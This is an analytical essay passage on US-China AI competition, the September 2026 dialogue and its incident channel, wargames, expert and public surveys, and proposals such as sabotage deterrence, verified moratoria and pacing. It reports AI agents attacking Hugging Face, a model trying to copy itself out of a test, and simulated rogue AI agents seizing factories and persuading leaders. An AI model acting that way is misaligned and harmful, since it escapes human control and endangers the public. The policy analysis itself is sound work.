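A country invites this suspicion when it says AI is too dangerous to develop quickly while trying to develop it faster than its rival. The United States would be more convincing if a proposed limit applied first, or most heavily, to its own companies, but its government has been reluctant to limit them at all.

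Some observers are equally suspicious of China's motives. Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar at a Taiwanese university, said that the Shenzhen meeting had achieved Xi's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A country that is behind may benefit from long talks if they discourage the leading country from tightening controls. But if that was Xi's plan, it has not worked very well, because the talks did not prevent the November chip rule.

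### Europe and the countries in between

The European Union has tried both to join the competition and to regulate it. The European Commission plans several "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, at a cost of tens of billions of euros. The largest data-centre operators are estimated to spend many times that amount in 2026 alone. The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies more computing power of their own, but they would not make Europe a third competitor at the frontier without much more spending.

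Europe may have more influence through its rules. Its AI Act requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the act lists loss of control among those risks. American companies therefore have a legal reason to study this danger even though their own government will not require it. But the act does not limit how capable their models may become.

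The American effort to contain China now affects other countries too. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody might divert them. Qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction, but their local competitors need Washington's permission to buy the same chips. This could make Chinese chips and models more attractive in those countries once the Chinese chips are good enough.

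### What the two governments agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the talks lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that these would be the first such talks under the Trump administration.

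Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). After the visit, the White House published the American list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Stan and Berkowitz report the American list's terms on AI.

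| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | Channel for SI incidents | Channel for AI incidents |
| New name for AI | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
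| Limit on AI development | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about the far more powerful systems that researchers call superintelligence. The name could cause trouble later, because governments that wanted to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense would first have to explain that they did not mean chatbots. The two versions also differ on whether China accepted the new name, a minor question that is much easier for two governments to settle than what counts as a dangerous model.

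Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, set narrow bounds for the talks. He wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China has taken the opposite position in public. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, three days after the United States published its plan for winning the race. But a new organisation would give China more influence over the rules, and Li did not offer to limit China's own models.

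The choice of negotiators may also shape the talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade teams have handled most of the AI talks this time, whereas the earlier round followed the pattern of diplomatic and scientific exchanges. The analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The trade teams meet often and have kept working together during several disputes, which should help the dialogue last. But negotiators who handle both trade and AI may be tempted to treat safety as something to exchange for chips or soybeans.

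Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule for the Commerce Department, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent could therefore offer to relax controls in return for Chinese cooperation on safety, but he is also the official China has most reason to blame for them.

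### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the dialogue should do. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and said competition would continue.

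Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI. The official Chinese account attributes this statement only to Xi and reports no new agreement about AI. The two sides agreed to prepare an "action plan" for strategic stability, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable.

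Bessent described a more definite result the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

China's published account does not mention this agreement. Xi's call for human control is compatible with it, so Bessent may have been describing a private understanding or giving a generous summary of a conversation. If China confirmed it, the agreement would go further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

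The military agreement would require little of either country, because most commanders want to stay in charge of their forces anyway. But it would be very hard to verify, because nobody outside a command centre could tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved whatever the machine recommended. Bessent's summary also does not define a "major" operation. The agreement might still discourage both countries from automating their most dangerous decisions.

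At the September and November meetings, the two governments did not agree to any limit on developing AI, such as capping the computing power that companies use, delaying a model, or refraining from building superintelligence. The military agreement, at most, restricts how armed forces may use AI once it is built.

China's account of Shenzhen does not mention the subjects that caused most friction, chip controls and the Nvidia scandal. In that scandal, Huang had a relationship with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of being a Chinese agent. Huang says he does not believe she was one, and China calls the accusation baseless. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant, George Chen, who said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

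### What an incident channel could do

The new channel for incidents is the most practical result of the talks. Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the American government had ordered the attack. A quick message that a test had gone wrong, with technical details that Chinese experts could check, might have stopped them from retaliating.

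But OpenAI did not learn of the July attack until a week later, so the American government would have had nothing to report until then. Companies would have to detect such accidents quickly and tell their government, which would have to admit to a rival that an American laboratory had lost track of its system. The admission could reveal how capable the system was. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, which would make later messages harder to believe.

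Stan and Berkowitz both note that the announcement left unclear what would count as an incident. If the channel covers only attacks that have already caused international damage, it may help prevent a war but will do little to prevent loss of control. If it also covers near misses inside laboratories, such as a model that tries to copy itself out of a test, each country could learn from the other's failures before they became disasters. Governments will find near misses harder to share because nobody outside would otherwise know about them.

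Exchanging testing methods could eventually matter more, because an agreement to limit dangerous capabilities would need tests that both sides trusted. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, which is a modest start. It would be a larger step for each country to show the other its test results on a particular model before release.

### A harder race or a managed one

So far, governments have considerably increased their spending on AI and their restrictions on each other while refusing to limit themselves, as we would expect if the race is hardening. If they were beginning to manage a shared danger, we would expect each to give something up for the sake of safety, but there are almost no examples of this.

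To compete with each other, the United States gives up sales by restricting chips, and China gives up computing power by buying few H200s while it builds its own chips. Both governments have given up almost nothing for safety, since neither has abandoned a model, closed a data centre or opened a laboratory to the other. Companies have gone further than governments, and some have proposed limits of their own.

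Statements from Trump and Xi give little reason to think that only mistrust keeps them from slowing down. Trump said the need to preserve American leadership made him reluctant to add guardrails. That would be a reason to keep racing even if China stopped, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. Xi's calls for coordination sound more like those of a player in a trust dilemma, but they are easy for him to make because China is behind and any joint slowdown would hold back American companies at the frontier. He has not offered to restrain Chinese companies, so his preference for coordination is untested.

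The best evidence for the more hopeful prediction is that the talks continued despite the autumn's disputes. Between September and late November there was a spy scandal, a new American chip rule and a series of hostile proposals in Congress, including a bill to end China's normal trade status. China threatened to retaliate against new curbs, but it did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still raised AI safety there. In April the two governments had no agreed channel for discussing AI. They have since created one, which they would have had little reason to do if they saw no shared danger.

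These states' actions therefore look more like an intensifying race, though they have also begun some crisis management. A similar mix followed the Cuban missile crisis, but nothing states agreed on AI in 2026 goes as far as the 1963 nuclear test ban.

After six months, there is little to judge the talks by. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, expects that meeting to bring stability but no great progress. The truce in the two countries' trade war expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials handling the tariff dispute may also be the ones responsible for continuing the AI dialogue.

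## What exercises and opinion surveys show

No government has yet had to respond to a rival reaching AGI, or to powerful AI agents spreading out of control around the world. Researchers have asked officials and analysts to act out such crises to learn how leaders might react. Others have surveyed AI researchers and the public about the dangers of AI, since a government is unlikely to hold back from something that neither it nor its voters fear.

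### Playing out the race

One of the older games, Intelligence Rising, began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and became a board game with fixed rules. It usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four or five hours.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), the main study of these games, draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of them over four years. It reports that races made the simulated world less stable, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players repeatedly negotiated agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was often crucial, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

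RAND's exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed and then discuss it again. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, and has published reports on some of them.

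| Exercise | Games | Who took part | What they faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Teams playing governments and companies | An open-ended AI race |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | People playing American officials | A Chinese crash programme to reach AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 officials and analysts | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 people | A biological threat involving AI |
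| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | A crisis caused with the help of AI |

The last two had less to do with the race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France who played members of a cabinet.

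### When players chose to race

The Two Moonshots exercise comes closest to posing the choice between racing and restraint. Players first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also favoured more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, if they thought the first country to reach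 AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

Players in the same game had the same information about China, so differences in China's behavior cannot explain their disagreement. They disagreed about how valuable a lead was and how large the danger was, as Aschenbrenner and his critics do. This supports the idea that two governments can face the same danger and still have different incentives.

But the scenario also assumes that China has a crash programme, which is one of the main points in dispute. The players questioned the technical claims behind China's timetable, but they could not discover that the programme did not exist. Nobody played China either, so the exercise did not test whether China would accept the understanding that some players wanted.

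### Blaming the wrong attacker

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half of the game, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

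- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move against China first in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

The players saw these responses as incompatible. A president who mobilised against China in the first week would have trouble asking for its help in the second. The players also leaned towards more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow, so waiting for better evidence would have been difficult.

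The delay in the game is realistic, since OpenAI took a week to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. The exercise is therefore a good reason for the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September, even if loss of control is unlikely. It also identified steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

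The players differed from a typical group of leaders. Of the 50, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one of the four games, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also looked for officials who worked on AI or were interested in it, and such officials may take a rogue AI system more seriously than a president who has never thought about one.

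### What the designers decide in advance

Smith and colleagues recommend games for exploring a problem when it is still unclear which factors matter. A game can reveal an option planners had missed or a move an opponent would misread, but it can't show how likely a war or an agreement is.

This is partly because there are so few games. A choice that players make in 39% of games would be missing from all six about one time in 20. But more games would not solve the main problem, which is that the designers determine much of what happens.

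In one role-playing game about the AI race, the United States responded to a Chinese attack with a larger nuclear strike. A coalition led by China won anyway, and a roll of a ten-sided die then determined that its advanced AI was safe. Suppose a rushed system in such a game is safe only on a roll of 1 to 4. If somebody built one in each of 43 games, about 26 games would end in disaster, but that number would only reflect the odds the designers chose.

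Moderators can have a similar influence. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories, more likely. The danger is plausible enough for a government to consider before imposing a ban, but the game is not evidence that a real ban would have this effect.

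Changing a single assumption can reverse the result of an exercise. In one game of an exercise designed in several versions by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and humanity kept control easily. In another game, China was the competent and worried one while the United States behaved more or less as expected, and the AI systems won easily.

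China had little to offer the United States when the United States was ahead and did not share its fears. Even in the game where the United States proposed the pause, China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. If China's position is really this weak, its calls for coordination will achieve little until the United States wants a limit too. But each version was played only once, so the results are very weak evidence. The exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence, so China has hardly any time to negotiate, and bolder Chinese players might have done better. The AI systems won partly by persuading the leaders they advised, and real systems may be less persuasive.

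### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Rendall and colleagues report that the combined forecast was a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the researchers also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks.

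According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of human control. The share depended on how the question was worded.

The typical expert estimate also depends on how the question is worded. Roussel and colleagues write that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. But if 51.4% of researchers give a disaster at least a 10% chance, the median answer to that question must be at least 10%. The two figures must therefore come from different questions, and someone could honestly quote either as the experts' view.

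These answers are a weak guide to the true probability. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, treaties or the behaviour of systems that don't yet exist. The survey also predates the acceleration that METR measured in 2026, so the forecast of 2047 is probably out of date. Estimates of the danger may also have changed, in either direction.

For a government deciding whether to race, the difference between expert risk estimates of 5% and 10% may matter less than how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. In the earlier worked example, a clear favourite would accept a risk of up to 29% if it took the milder view of catastrophe, but only 2% if it took the harsher one. At either expert estimate, a favourite with the milder view could therefore keep racing, while one with the harsher view would want an agreement.

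Both sides of the debate can also cite the survey. An official could see a reason to race by focusing only on the forecast of technological progress at ten times the normal speed, which would make a lead much more valuable, or a reason to stop by focusing only on the chance of disaster. The players in Two Moonshots divided in much the same way.

### What Americans say about slowing down

Americans have told pollsters that they are worried about AI and would support restraint. The figures in the table come from Roussel and colleagues.

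| Date published | Pollster | Opinion | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction | 43% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |

About 60% also supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which the Future of Life Institute had called for in 2023. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and two of Roussel's co-authors work there. Its poll may still be right, but this is a reason to look for the same result elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the institute's, but that poll came out more than two years earlier and was about whether AI was risky,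 not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues also cite these polls as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. The polls show widespread concern but do not establish a trend. The two 2023 polls came out about a month apart and differ by 18 percentage points, presumably because more people will agree that AI is risky than will say they worry about extinction. The three-point difference between 2023 and 2025 is small by comparison, so it is weak evidence of change. To establish a trend, pollsters would need to ask the same question repeatedly.

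People who say superintelligence should wait until it is safe may still disagree about what the United States should do if China refuses to wait. A voter might most want both countries to hold back, but prefer racing to stopping alone. That voter could consistently tell one pollster that nobody should build superintelligence yet and another that America must stay ahead of China.

Opponents of a ban appeal to the fear of stopping while other countries continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, responded to the 2025 call for a ban by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This argument concerns a pause by one country, so it does not contradict the 64% who want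 superintelligence to wait. A joint pause would also need China's consent, and none of these polls covers China.

### Whether opinion has moved governments

States act on the danger they perceive, so a change of opinion could end a race even if the technology stayed the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that this has begun to happen. After AI researchers issued public warnings in the spring of 2023, President Biden signed an order that October requiring developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States set up institutes to study AI safety, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes.

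The timing suggests that the warnings had some influence, but governments had also just watched AI become much more capable, and they might have acted anyway. Their response was also modest. They gained information and expertise but did not stop anyone from building a more powerful system.

Some of these measures did not last either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although polls before and after found that most Americans were worried about AI or favoured restraint. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's account of how AI development could end badly. But the administration still prioritises winning the race. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Rendall and colleagues, Trump said in September 2026 that reining in AI would take only a smart president.

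Public opposition may be slowing AI in a less direct way. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, lists a "growing public backlash" against the effects of an unregulated race, including data centres that use a lot of resources, alongside the limited supply of skilled workers and capital. It adds that regulation "does not feature on that list". People who object to a data centre near their homes could delay superintelligence even if they have no opinion about it, or they could just drive the construction to another state or country.

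The renewed talks between the United States and China are harder to attribute to public opinion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) writes that prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since Trump and Xi discussed the subject in May. Leaders can start such talks without pressure from voters and abandon them with few political consequences at home.

Elections are the most obvious way for American opinion to change policy. Roussel and colleagues point out that the party in power wants to stay there, which can lead it to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interests. If voters came to care enough about the danger, the same incentive could lead it towards restraint. But a politician has little to gain from slowing AI down if voters who say they are worried about it still vote on prices or immigration. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 does not show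 that Americans voted to slow AI down. A better test will come when the new Congress has to decide whether to limit what American companies may build, while opponents warn that limits would help China.

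## Proposals for making restraint hold

A government that wanted to slow AI down would need assurance that its rival was slowing down too. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to provide that assurance. The proposals differ most in what would happen to a country that cheated.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that restraint may not need an agreement. They expect states to disable any AI project that could let a rival dominate them, and they call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.

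*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A state might begin by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases might destroy data centres or chip factories. If governments expect this, they may keep their own companies away from provocative projects so that rivals have no need to attack.

In the earlier worked example, joint restraint was worth 60 to each country, while a country that raced in secret could expect 90. Suppose successful sabotage reduces that 90 to 30. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing in secret is worth 90 − 60*s*, which is less than 60 when *s* is greater than one half. Deterrence can therefore work even if spies and saboteurs often fail.

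The rival also has to be willing to attack. In the same example, letting the cheat continue is worth 18 to the rival. If stopping the cheat is worth 50 and a war is worth 0, the rival does better to attack as long as the chance of war is below 64%. This makes the threat believable, but it also could give a government good reason to accept a very high risk of war.

Spies and satellites can find a large data centre but have much more trouble telling what runs inside it. An intelligence explosion could begin with a better algorithm on chips that were serving customers the week before. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival state is making a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect nine in ten real bids but also raise the alarm in one in ten years when there is no bid. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and a state that acted on all of them would mostly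 attack ordinary research.

Sabotage may also just delay a project, since copies of the model and the knowledge of how to train it can survive the loss of a building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. But companies need better security to keep thieves out.

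Tan argues in an essay for the Lowy Institute that deterrence fails in a winner-takes-all race because each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other launch first. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sabotage would come before anybody had a system to launch. Whether it would come that early depends on how much warning a state gets. If the decisive leap took a year, a state could try a covert cyberattack and see whether it worked, but if the leap took three weeks, the state might have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing.

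Deterrence by sabotage would also do more to protect states from each other than to protect people from AI. Two countries advancing at the same speed might not sabotage each other, because neither would appear to be seeking dominance, even though either could lose control of its AI systems.

### A verified moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement did not explain how to enforce the ban.

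Researchers then began drafting treaties. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, refers to one draft, from November 2025, as "Plan S". It would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs.
2. Members register their advanced chips and move them into declared data centres.
3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing.
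4. Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to check.

The size of a training run is the number of calculations it takes. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁴ calculations and an advanced chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about three days, 100 chips would need more than nine months, and 16 chips about five years. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small groups of chips and concentrate on large ones.

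| What inspectors would check | How they could check it | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Record them at the factory and count them again later | Divert chips or build a secret factory |
| Where chips are | Visit them, or have each chip report its location | Fake the reports |
| Large data centres | Use satellites, electricity records and visits | Spread the work over many small sites |
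| Training runs | Monitor how the chips calculate and communicate | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Research on algorithms | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Work in secret on a few computers |

A trusted computer could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. If somebody extracted the key, another device could send signed replies while the chip was in a different country.

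Tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. But inspectors would first have to find the chips already sold, including those smuggled into China.

The draft treaty's supporters accept that it has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. It could also create new opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though the supporters think racing creates more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a strong argument against America stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also binds China, unless China could cheat undetected.

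Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a long moratorium. If every year they halved the computing needed for a given result, then after five years a training run at the legal limit could do what takes 32 times as much computing today. The coalition could keep lowering the limit or rely on the research ban to slow such improvements. But the research ban would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check, and the treaty would depend on it more each year.

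### Pacing

Amodei wants to slow AI development through what he calls pacing. Companies would keep training models, but they would have time to make each one safe, and outsiders could confirm that they had. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

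In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
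- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. METR's October assessment of the company shows how such access might work between rivals. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A neutral inspector could report to two governments on the same terms, provided both trusted the inspector's judgment.

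In November Amodei outlined a law that would add government testing and a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

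Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company continues its other research during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. The table gives the median estimates for the waiting periods.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
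|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, a waiting period should matter more than a late start to one training run, because each model helps to build the next and the wait slows that whole process. If a new generation takes six months to build and cannot begin until the wait is over, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about 40% longer. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle three and a half times as long.

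Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how much time people need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. But Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the United States could not slow down for two years and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.

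American restraint might slow China somewhat even without an agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The effect would be greatest if China depended heavily on American research, and smaller if Chinese companies were already making their own discoveries.

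The communication professor Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company winning the race should not set the pace for everyone. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown could protect its position. Amodei does ask for laws and outside evaluators, which would take some decisions away from him. But until there is a law, the main penalty for breaking a promise to go slowly is bad publicity.

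### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a different way to set the pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on a series of limits. A company would have to put safeguards in place before moving past each one.

The laboratories would need a common measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as unsure about the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which falls as prediction improves.

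Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, even though they would help competitors judge its progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he objected that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples, including the OpenAI models.

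| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped companies at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it. A limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because it leaves a model's goals uncertain.

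The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests, because Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements. Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. A shared limit would need a shared test run by somebody other than the companies.

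Governments could also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland prefers this to a rule that blocks models without adequate safety measures, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials and companies would constantly dispute whether a model was safe enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. An evaluator could check such figures more easily than a claim that a model is safe, though a company might still report computing power used for research as customer service.

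### A joint programme

Under a joint programme, governments would put their best researchers and largest data centres into one international project and forbid comparable work elsewhere. All the partners would see the same results, so none would have to fear another's secret breakthrough. A country that cheated would have far fewer chips and people than the project it had left.

But each partner would also learn how to build the most advanced systems, and could take that knowledge when it left. The country that housed the data centres might seize them. In 1946, American planners proposed spreading nuclear plants across several countries. Doing the same with data centres would help less, because a departing partner could copy the model before losing access to the chips.

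A shared project would also give enormous power to the people who ran it, with no competitor to reveal their mistakes. Its partners could publish their safety research and rotate control. They would still need to agree on what the AI should be allowed to do, which the United States and China may find harder than agreeing on what neither should build.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement under which companies keep competing but their work is made public. The project calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in a post, also called *AI 2040*, that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

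Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it was doing so. Companies would publish all their AI research, and dozens of them would catch up with the leaders. Rival powers would install monitoring devices in each other's facilities to enforce pauses in training. Each side would also put its newest computers where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing the chips it needed to win. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It is deterrence by sabotage, but with inspections to reduce false alarms and agreed targets that an attacker could reach.

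In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. They report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with public projects.

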